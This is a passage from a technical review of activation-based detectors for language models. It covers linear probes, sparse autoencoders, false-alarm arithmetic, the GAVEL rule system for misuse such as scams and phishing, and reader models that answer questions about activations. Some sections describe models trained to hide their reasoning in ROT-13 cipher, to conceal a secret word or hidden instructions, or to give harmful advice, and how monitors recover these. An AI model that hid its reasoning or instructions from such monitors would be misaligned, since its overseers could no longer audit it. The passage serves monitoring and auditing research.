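With 144 training examples each, language model fees are about $0.008 per construct, or roughly $130 for 16,000 constructs. The previous section covers when 144 examples are enough. Running the detectors adds little computation. On Llama-3-8B, a linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself takes about 8 billion, so 500 probes add 0.03% to the computation and 16,000 add less than 1%.

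A larger set of constructs doesn't necessarily contain proportionally more distinct ones. The 16,000 constructs include both "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues". Wu and colleagues found that the directions for such constructs lie close together, which is a good sign that the directions are meaningful. But AxBench doesn't test whether the detector for one of them also triggers on examples of the other.

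Replacing the model would normally mean refitting every detector. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues fitted ReFT-r1 directions for the same constructs on both Gemma models and learned a single linear map, plus an offset, from one set to the other. They applied the map to 500 constructs not used to learn it. Directions mapped from the small model to the large one reached an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.966 for directions fitted on the large model. Those mapped from the large model to the small one reached 0.954, compared with 0.965 for directions fitted on the small model. Learning the map takes thousands of constructs fitted on both models, so the map mainly saves work on constructs that users add later.

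### Features first, names later

Sparse autoencoders reverse the order of work, finding directions first and leaving the naming for later. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

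The function $\sigma$ sets a feature to zero unless its value passes a learned threshold. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. A larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder use fewer features for each activation, at some cost in accuracy. Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for the Gemma models, includes dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 features.

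A sparse autoencoder is trained without reference to any construct. After training, a language model typically reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of that feature. Someone who wants a coercion detector can search the descriptions for a match. Jørgensen and Hansen treat a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, and they caution that the set may not be exhaustive.

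On AxBench, autoencoder features chosen by their descriptions had a mean AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated the 144 training examples, the mean rose to 0.917. This closed 90% of the gap to difference in means, so most of the shortfall came from the descriptions and from how features were matched to constructs. But this method requires labelled examples, and difference in means does slightly better with the same examples and without an autoencoder.

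Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder probes do not improve detection on average, which supports the same conclusion. Their datasets did not come from a list of autoencoder features, so the result doesn't share that weakness of AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen's May 2026 reply to AxBench is about steering. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well on several forums as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 on AxBench, but prompting still worked better.

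The reply gives good reason to think that AxBench understated what sparse autoencoders can do for steering. Wu and colleagues had themselves blamed poor descriptions for part of the weak performance. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs of features and tags that matched best, whereas a user needs a feature for one particular construct. Their method also uses human labels, so it gives up the main attraction of sparse autoencoders, which is that they need no labelled data.

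Steering results don't reliably predict detection results. In the table, logistic regression is nearly the best detector but steers worse than a feature chosen by name. Choosing features with labelled examples instead of by name greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. *METASTEER* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained a steering method on AxBench's data for 16,000 constructs. The method beat prompting on all six models tested, but it doesn't produce detectors.

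### Combining layers

Each detector in AxBench reads a single layer. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) combined every layer of a model. For each layer, they trained a predictor on the last token's activation and extracted one or more directions from that predictor. They then projected the activations onto these directions and trained a final predictor on the projections from all layers.

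The predictors can be nonlinear. To get directions out of a nonlinear predictor $f$, the method computes

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training activations. The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ points the way in which the prediction changes fastest at $x_i$. The leading eigenvectors of $M$ are therefore the directions that matter most across the training set. For a purely linear score, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so $M = ww^\top$ and the only direction it yields is $w$. For a nonlinear predictor, the method refits $f$ with $M$ determining which differences between activations count most, and repeats.

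On HaluEval, a test of whether an answer contains made-up information, the combined nonlinear method was 93.8% accurate with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 92.8% for logistic regression on the best single layer. The difference was larger when Beaglehole and colleagues applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general. Single-layer logistic regression fell to 71.0%, while logistic regression over all layers reached 81.8%. The best combination reached 84.6%, and linear regression at both stages reached 84.0%. So most of the gain came from using several layers, and little came from the nonlinear predictors.

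Combining layers did not always help. On HaluEval-Wild, which sorts queries into six types, a nonlinear predictor on one layer did best, at 70.2% against 66.7% for the best combination. With only 50 test queries, the difference could easily be noise.

Combining layers takes more compute as the number of constructs grows. With one direction at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, 16,000 detectors would need about 2.1 billion multiplications per token, a quarter of what the model itself uses. For 500 detectors, the share would be under 1%.

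### A few tokens carry the signal

Being more selective about tokens can also improve a detector. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied texts and images in which annotators had marked where each construct occurs. Many of the marked tokens scored no higher than tokens from examples without the construct. In one image collection, only about 40% of marked tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the construct, even at the best layer. Yet most images containing a construct had at least one token above that level.

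A detector can exploit this by counting only single tokens that score above a high threshold. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this method had an F1 of 0.45 on GoEmotions, a text dataset about emotions. Averaging over tokens gave 0.28, and using the last token gave 0.21. The best alternative, a single vector representing the whole text, reached 0.35. On the essays of the PERSUADE dataset, this method scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.55. Detection got worse when the threshold included more than the top 5–10% of marked tokens.

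Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention, the mechanism by which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Suppose that one part of a layer both reads and writes a construct's direction. A token with score $s_i$ then changes to

$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of reading and writing. High-scoring tokens put more weight on other high-scoring tokens, so they gain the most.

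Take 20 tokens with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and let $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. After one step, the scores are about 0.14, 1.58 and 3.42. The gap between the top two tokens has grown from 1 to 1.84, while the gap below them has grown from 1 to 1.44. (If the step repeats too many times, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among the high scores fade.)

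AxBench probably loses some accuracy because it labels every token in a positive text as positive. If the construct appears in only one sentence of a text, most of those labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues also describe how they score whole texts inconsistently, as the maximum over tokens in one place and the mean in another, so we can't tell from their results which works better.

### How false alarms add up

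Suppose 500 detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and make errors independently. The probability that none of them fires on a text containing none of the constructs is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$. At least one therefore fires on 99.3% of such texts, with an average of five false positives per text.

Real detectors share some of their mistakes. If the 500 detectors fell into 50 groups of ten that always fired together, only $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$ of clean texts would set off an alarm. But clean texts would still average five alarms each, because each affected text would set off nearly 13 detectors on average. A confound shared across detectors, such as the style of the model that wrote all the positive examples, could easily cause such clusters.

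To keep the chance of any false alarm on a clean text at 1% with 500 independent detectors, each detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 149,000 clean texts without a single false alarm, by the same reasoning as Gao's minimum of 59 cases for a 5% rate. AxBench's standard test has around 36 negatives per construct, so one false alarm gives a rate of almost 3%.

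A strict threshold also reduces recall. If the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942, the best average on AxBench, finds 46% of positives at a false positive rate of 1% and only 3% at a rate of 0.002%. Under the same assumption, finding 95% of positives at a 1% false positive rate would require an AUROC of about 0.9975.

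Even a detector that good produces mostly false alarms if its construct is rare. Suppose that one text in 10,000 is positive, recall is 95% and the false positive rate is 1%. A million texts then contain 100 positives, of which the detector finds 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 negatives, or 9,999 texts. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

For half of the alarms to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

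A slower, more careful check of each flagged text would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first check and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, it would probably repeat some of the first check's mistakes. Users can also reduce false alarms by switching on only the detectors they need. With five independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 4.9% of clean texts set off an alarm.

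### Crowded directions

A model with a few thousand numbers per activation can't give each of 16,000 constructs a perpendicular direction. Suppose an activation is a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ along directions $v_i$ of length 1. A detector that reads along direction $v_j$ gets

$$v_j^\top x = f_j + \sum_{i \ne j} f_i\,(v_i^\top v_j).$$

The sum is interference from other features in the text. If the directions were random in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, each overlap $v_i^\top v_j$ would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$. Fifty other features, each of strength 1, would add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}/48 \approx 0.15$, compared with a signal of 1. If the noise is roughly normal, a threshold of about 0.6 would give a false positive rate of one in 50,000 and still catch over 99% of positives.

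Adding detectors doesn't make this noise worse, because a probe reads the activations without changing them. The noise depends on how many features the text activates. Overlap between related constructs is a bigger worry. Among 16,000 random directions, the closest to any given one would typically have a cosine of about 0.08, but the directions for ambition and greed are likely to be much closer than that. Users with both detectors would often see them fire together.

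In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition became the standard explanation for why single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons weren't a natural unit for people to interpret and turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to understand than that. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata presents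 this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a different Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would fire in a passage, but the negative examples were random text, which is much easier to rule out than hard negatives. Some neurons had several unrelated roles.

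Part of the earlier confusion may come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

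Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the activations that probes read would still contain interference. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the activation. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, so 458,752 vectors share 4,096 dimensions and must overlap. Many neurons can also be active at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

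Neurons could still give users a set of detectors that needs no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons to detect harmful text based on what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A user with no labels might start from a neuron, while one who can collect 144 labelled examples, the number AxBench uses, will probably do better with a probe.

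## Can new constructs be composed from a fixed set of detectors?

Someone who has a detector for threats and another for instructions may be able to detect coercion without labelling new data, by flagging conversations that contain both. Twenty-three yes-or-no detectors can produce $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, different patterns of results, so a small set could in principle cover many constructs.

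*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt to compose new constructs from a fixed set of detectors. Its approach comes from cybersecurity, where defenders write rules for recognising attacks and share them through tools such as Snort and YARA. The system uses a model's activations to detect which of 23 "cognitive elements" are present in a conversation, then applies Boolean rules that combine these yes-or-no results with AND, OR and NOT.

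### From elements to rules

Seven of the elements are directives to the user: buy, click, download, go somewhere, grant access, provide information and send something. Three are tasks (creating content, building trust and writing database queries), six are behaviours such as threatening or masquerading as a human, and seven are topics such as taxation or payment tools.

GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short training examples for each element, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. The researchers instruct the model under study to think about making threats while revising the example, and record its activations as it writes the revision. The elements were easier to classify this way than when the model only read the example or revised it with no element named. This also means that the model's own concept of a threat shapes what the detector learns, regardless of the written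 definition.

The detector is a single small recurrent network, which carries memory between steps. It reads five tokens at a time and outputs 23 probabilities, one per element. Its input is the output of the attention mechanism at about 14 middle-to-late layers. The rules caught an average of 95.5% of misuse conversations with this input, compared with 82.3% when the detector used the output of the layers' other main component. Each training example counts as positive for its own element and negative for the other 22, but the detector still learned to report several elements at once. In 54% of the malicious dialogues it caught, some tokens had more than one active element.

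The last component is a list that records which elements have appeared so far, usually over the whole conversation. Each rule is a formula over this list. The rule for tax scams is

$$\text{Threaten} \wedge \text{Taxation},$$

where $\wedge$ means AND. Suppose an assistant posing as a tax official begins by telling the user that last year's return contains an error. Taxation crosses its threshold and the list records it, but the rule does not fire. The user replies that an accountant checked the return, which changes neither entry. The assistant then warns that the police will come tomorrow unless the user pays today. Now the list has Threaten as well, so the rule fires, even though the last message didn't mention tax.

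### Nine constructs, nine rules

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine rules on conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges, also written by GPT-4.1. Each category had 150 misuse conversations, 50 of which they used to set thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. For racism, the harmless set included questions about the history of ethnic groups. The table compares the rules with a classifier trained on activations from each whole category. Both use activations from Mistral-7B, an open model. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that a detector does not flag.

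| Construct | Rule | Balanced accuracy, category classifier | Balanced accuracy, rule | False positive rate, category classifier | False positive rate, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| SQL injection (a database attack) | Write query AND incorrect syntax | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as human OR sycophantic) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
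| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Racism | Create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Romance scam | Engage emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
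| E-commerce scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any directive | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rules average 0.96 and the category classifiers 0.92, but most of that gap comes from phishing and elections. On the other seven categories, both average about 0.96, and the category classifiers are better on tax scams and SQL injection. The category classifiers were trained on 9,000 malicious dialogues, apparently with no harmless ones, so they couldn't learn what separates phishing from an innocent conversation about email. The rules had no harmless training data either, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how the rules would do against a category classifier trained with hard negatives, which a careful user would build.

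The order reverses on ordinary conversation, where the rules raised more false alarms than the category classifier. The rules raised false alarms on 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chats with an assistant, and on 0.8% from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The classifier's rates were 3% and close to zero, respectively. If the 8.8% counts an alarm from any of the nine rules, and the rules err independently and equally often, each rule misfires on about 1% of chats. Many of these alarms may come from the four rules that include "create content", since that is a large part of what people ask assistants to do.

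The element detectors were trained only on English examples but transferred well to Spanish and Mandarin. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested four of the rules in both languages. Recall was 95–97% in Spanish and 86–98% in Mandarin, compared with 86–100% in English, and no false positive rate exceeded 2%. The tax-scam rule had higher recall in Spanish (97%) and Mandarin (98%) than in English (86%).

Given only the text and the definitions behind the rules, GPT-4 also caught 94% of the misuse conversations on average, the same as the rules in that comparison. Its false positive rate was about 6%, against 1% for the rules, with elections accounting for most of the difference. The rules need much less computation, adding less than 1% to the time Mistral-7B takes per token.

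### How errors combine

Let $p_i$ be the probability that detector $i$ fires. If the detectors err independently, a rule that joins them fires with probability

$$p_{\text{AND}} = \prod_i p_i, \qquad p_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

Two detectors with 90% recall therefore have a combined recall of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ under AND. If each has a 5% false positive rate, both fire on only 0.25% of conversations that contain neither element. OR raises both recall and the false positive rate. Seven detectors with a 5% false positive rate each have a combined rate of $1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%$ under OR, and the romance and e-commerce rules each have all seven directives inside an OR. The other conditions in each rule lower this rate. In the e-commerce rule, two further conditions with a 5% false positive rate each reduce it to less than 0.1%.

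The 0.25% figure is too optimistic for the conversations that matter most. In an honest conversation about tax, Taxation correctly fires 90% of the time. The rule then misfires whenever Threaten also fires by mistake, so its false positive rate is $0.9 \times 0.05 = 4.5\%$. An AND rule therefore rejects a near miss only about as reliably as its detector for the one missing element does.

Longer conversations also produce more false alarms, because detected elements stay on the list. If each of two elements has a 5% chance of a false detection in one conversation, each has about a 9.8% chance in a conversation twice as long. The false-alarm rate for the rule that requires both nearly quadruples, from 0.25% to 0.95%.

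Shared mistakes change these figures. For two detectors that each fire with probability $p$, and whose firing has correlation $\rho$,

$$p_{\text{AND}} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

A correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ raises the false positive rate of the two-element rule from 0.25% to 2.6%, while recall improves only from 81% to 85.5%. For OR, correlation lowers the false positive rate from 30% to as little as 5%, just as it lowered the rate for the 500 separate detectors.

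Correlated errors seem likely in GAVEL because one network produces all 23 outputs, one language model wrote all the examples, and some definitions overlap. The definition of Threaten gives tax consequences as an example, so a stern but genuine letter about late-payment penalties could set off both halves of the tax-scam rule. Multiplying error rates gives a rough estimate of how a rule will perform, but the user still has to test the rule on whole conversations.

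Although the system allows NOT, none of the nine rules uses it. NOT would turn the negated detector's misses into false alarms. If a rule exempts fiction using a fiction detector with 90% recall, the exemption fails on 10% of stories. The exemption may also come too late if a threat appears before anything marks the text as a story.

### What a rule can and can't express

Rules can express some constructs that a single linear probe cannot. The earlier disagreement example, in which exactly one of two parties accepts a claim, can be written as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives some evidence that this works in practice. Its test construct was grammatical agreement, which depends on whether a subject and a verb match in number. A fixed rule on the scores of five simpler probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.805, better than either linear method tested.

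But a rule's result depends only on which elements have appeared. If two conversations contain the same elements and only one has the construct, any rule misclassifies one of them.

The clearest loss when composing constructs from a fixed set of detectors is who does what to whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that plans to deceive a user and a user who plans to deceive a model, which involve the same concepts. Linear probes on the full activations of three models identified almost perfectly who was acting and who was acted upon, so the models do contain this information. The probes failed only on a small, word-like part of the activations that other researchers had proposed for monitoring. A developer could therefore train separate elements for "the assistant threatens the user" and "someone else threatens the user". GAVEL defines Threaten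 as something the assistant does, but the detector's only negative examples are those for the other 22 elements, and nothing in that design teaches it to ignore a threat that the assistant is quoting. A coercion rule that combines Threaten with any directive could fire when someone describes an abusive partner's threats and the assistant tells them to go to a shelter.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more general remedy. Some probes first detect names and countries separately. A "binding probe" then matches each name to its country, using a part of the activations where concepts that belong together have similar values. This produces statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". A Boolean rule would establish only that the text mentions Greg and Italy, which would also be true if someone else lived there. The method still needs a list of names, countries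 and relations in advance.

The tax-scam rule also ignores the order of detections and the distance between them. It would fire if a user asked about a tax deduction and, an hour later in the same conversation, got help with a villain's threats for a novel. Counting only detections that occur close together would prevent this, but it would also miss scams that build up slowly, as romance scams usually do.

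Degree is the other casualty, since a threat to cancel dinner and a threat to kill set the same entry. Rozenfeld and colleagues offer a graded score for rules that join $k$ elements with AND, the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$S = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i)\Big)^{1/k}.$$

They say the score drops steeply if any required element is missing, but this is true only of short rules. If one element has a probability of 0.05 and the rest have 0.95, a rule with two elements scores 0.22 and a rule with four scores 0.46. The probabilities also measure how confident the detector is that a threat is present, not how serious the threat is.

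*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), an earlier system for moderating text, gives each rule a weight and scores every combination of true and false categories. The score is the combination's probability according to the category classifiers, multiplied by $e^{w}$ for each rule of weight $w$ that it satisfies. Suppose the classifiers put self-harm at 0.8 and "unsafe" at 0.5, and a rule of weight 2 states that self-harm implies unsafe. Only self-harm without unsafe breaks the rule, so every other combination has its score multiplied by $e^{2}$, and the probability of "unsafe" rises to 0.76. Unlike plain Boolean rules, this method also lets the probability of one category affect those of related categories. However, the weights need setting, and an exact calculation over 23 elements would go through all 8.4 million combinations. *R²-Guard* groups related categories to avoid most of that work.

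### When the vocabulary runs out

The rules suggest that the 23 elements may not extend far beyond the nine constructs they were made for. Seven of the nine rules contain an element that no other rule uses, such as taxation for tax scams or electoral politics for propaganda. One of these seven, the romance rule, could work without its unique element, building trust, because the rule allows an alternative. The other two rules, for phishing and e-commerce scams, need only elements that other rules also use. So a developer who had covered eight of these constructs would usually have had to make a new element for the ninth. The 23 elements would also be little help in detecting constructs such as ambition or envy.

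The same thing happened when Rozenfeld and colleagues tried a tenth construct, an assistant that covertly promotes a medical service while appearing to give neutral advice. The rule was

$$\text{Healthcare} \wedge (\text{Being deceptive} \vee \text{Promoting}) \wedge (\text{Build trust} \vee \text{Role playing}),$$

where $\vee$ means OR. Only "build trust" was on the original list. The rule caught 73% of 250 positive conversations and flagged 1% of 100 negatives, while GPT-4 caught 24%. That is a good result on a subtle construct. But one of the new elements is "being deceptive", which is at least as hard to define and detect as the construct it helps to build.

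Adding an element requires another few hundred examples and retraining the shared detector, so new rules avoid retraining only if they use existing elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues automate much of this work with a tool that drafts a rule from a description of the unwanted behaviour, identifies missing elements and writes examples for them. A second language model checks the output. On outside benchmarks, these automatic rules caught 76% of phishing examples, 97% of political-risk examples, 91% of ethnoracial hate speech and 98% of homophobic text. They report no false positive rates for these tests, so the results don't show how often the rules also flag harmless text.

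Elements can be too narrow or too broad. Very narrow elements make rules unwieldy, because hate speech, for example, would need one for every variety. Joining them with AND also lowers recall, so four required elements with 95% recall each give 81% together. Very broad elements bring back the false alarms of whole-category classifiers. Rozenfeld and colleagues advise starting from one concrete misuse, such as a financial scam by phone, then choosing a few elements that capture it, and then writing the rule. This advice is sensible, but it also explains why the vocabulary fits the original nine constructs so closely.

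Each element is itself a construct, so the earlier definition checklist applies to it. "Masquerade as human" means adopting a human persona, including experiences, emotions or memories. This doesn't settle whether an assistant masquerades when a user has asked it to play a detective in a game. The rules need the same scrutiny, because a genuine support assistant that tells a customer to enter a new card number meets every condition of the e-commerce rule, which has no element for fraud. That rule's false positive rate on related harmless conversations is 0.00 in the main results, 0.04 in the comparison with GPT-4 and 0.14 in a comparison of activation types. The election rule also covers a neutral guide to registering to vote. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when given the definitions behind the rules, and none without them.

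### Rules that people can read

Boolean rules require an exact statement of what counts as a violation. Rozenfeld and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is too rigid for abstract behaviour, but they consider it a strength because other people can audit, dispute and adapt the statement. In conference slides with the same title, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) add that developers work on the same safety problems in isolation. Since the examples and rules are plain text, one organisation can publish them and another can use them on a different model after retraining the detector. The same text worked on four models from different companies.

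The reply is convincing as far as the rules go. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) shows that when a rule is only part of a detector's input, it can have no effect on the detector's accuracy. Deleting or swapping the regulation left accuracy unchanged in detectors meant to check text against written regulations. One guard model flagged a company for keeping data for 400 days under a 90-day limit, and still flagged it after the limit was removed. In GAVEL, the rule sits outside the network, so removing a condition is certain to change which patterns raise an alarm.

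An audit can also find mistakes. GAVEL gives its phishing rule in words and as a formula, and the two don't match. The words include a directive to grant access, while the formula has the number for providing information. A careful reader can catch that, but the element detectors are harder to check. The system shows which tokens triggered an element, so a user can see that "police" triggered Threaten, but they would need further tests to find out whether the detector responds to threats or merely to mentions of the police.

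## Can a construct be detected from a description alone?

Extending GAVEL's vocabulary takes a few hundred examples per element. It would be far easier to type "coercion", or a sentence defining it, and get back a working detector. Several methods come close, but each still depends on a source that determines which texts count as coercion. That source may be the model's own knowledge of the word, sentences that another model writes, or the questions and answers researchers used to train a reader model.

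### One word as the only example

A direction can come from a single name. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. When a question asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to work out that this is Sally Ride, but it writes her name only in cipher. To find those passages, Fang and Marks ran the model on the plain words "Sally Ride", took the last token's activation at each layer, and subtracted a baseline from random words:

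$$w = a_{\text{Sally Ride}} - a_{\text{random}}.$$

The similarity between this direction and the model's activations peaked where the ciphered reasoning discussed Ride, most clearly around layer 20. The published results give similarity curves but no AUROC or false positive rate, so they don't show how well a detector with a threshold would perform.

The method is a difference in means with one positive example. In the earlier idealised case, with 2,304 coordinates and class means six standard deviations apart, one positive and unlimited negatives give an AUROC of only about 0.70. A bare name may do better than a random positive passage, because it contains little besides the concept. "Sally Ride" is also unambiguous, which helps. A direction made from the word "ambition" might respond more strongly to a dictionary entry than to a story about a woman who works day and night on an app.

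A pair of prompts can convey more than a single word can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a direction from two matched prompts, one stating that the model was being tested and the other a control, but they used it to steer the model and not as a detector.

### Sentences written on request

An agent can also write the examples. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini tools for working with activations. Given a construct's name, the agent writes 25 sentences as contrast pairs and takes the difference in means. A text's score is its highest token score.

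On ten AxBench constructs, these directions had a mean AUROC of 0.892, or 0.856 against hard negatives alone. Difference in means, using AxBench's 144 labelled examples, averaged 0.942, though on a much larger set of constructs. The ten-construct test had only 48 hard negatives, about five per construct, so misranking one can change a construct's hard-negative AUROC by about 0.2.

The agent that writes the positive examples also decides what counts as one. But a user can read 25 sentences in a few minutes, delete the bad ones and add any kind that the agent left out. The detector takes no more compute to run than any other linear probe. Coverage is still a problem, since 25 sentences may be plenty for a construct with only one kind of example but far too few for one as broad as instruction-following. Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge that the method also can't detect a construct that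 no single direction isolates.

### Weights predicted from text

A network could in principle learn to turn a description into a detector's weights by training on thousands of constructs that already have detectors. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to image classifiers that first score an image on concepts, such as features of a bird, and then combine the scores to name the species. It uses a network that takes a numerical representation of a concept's text and predicts how much that concept should count towards each class. Users can then replace the list of concepts without retraining the whole classifier, though the method generalises best after a short round of fine-tuning.

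Even in the work on images, the predicted weights don't detect the concept, and the training signal comes from a separate model that compares images with text. For language models, the closest methods produce steering directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite HyperSteer, which turns a prompt into a steering vector, and leave producing probes from descriptions to future work. On AxBench, methods that steered well did not necessarily detect well, so steering results are weak evidence that predicted detectors would work.

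### Asking a reader model

A user can ask a reader model in words whether the construct is present. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 as LatentQA. They generated conversations in which an instruction gave the assistant a persona, such as a pirate. They then trained a model to answer questions about the assistant, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using activations from the conversation. A language model that could see the instruction wrote the correct answers.

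Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer any question about an activation. Each reader is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, the one whose activations it reads. Its prompt has a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the reader's second layer, the software adds each activation $v$ to the vector $h$ already at its placeholder:

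$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. Inserting $v = (0, 10)$ rescales it to length 5, so it adds $(0, 5)$ and gives $(3, 9)$. Inserting $(0, 100)$ gives the same result. This rescaling lets one reader handle activations from different layers, but it discards the inserted activation's length, which a linear probe can use.

The training set had about a million examples. About 64,000 came from LatentQA, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions made from seven labelled datasets, about topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The other 600,000 asked for the words just before or after the activations, so the answers came from the text. Training a reader took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. A user who asks about coercion relies on the reader to generalise from questions like "Is this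 a negative review?" and on what the underlying model has already learned about the word.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether readers could find information in activations that was missing from the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. From activations on a prompt demanding the word, the reader named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It also recovered 59% of another model's hidden instructions, compared with 52%.

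Other models had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. The reader received the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, and an auditing agent used its answers to work out what had changed. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the training but not that the advice was harmful. An earlier tool scored about the same. In another test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the reader had to recover those facts from activations on a person's name. Readers for the open models were right only about 14% of the time, although the models themselves answered over 80% of direct questions correctly.

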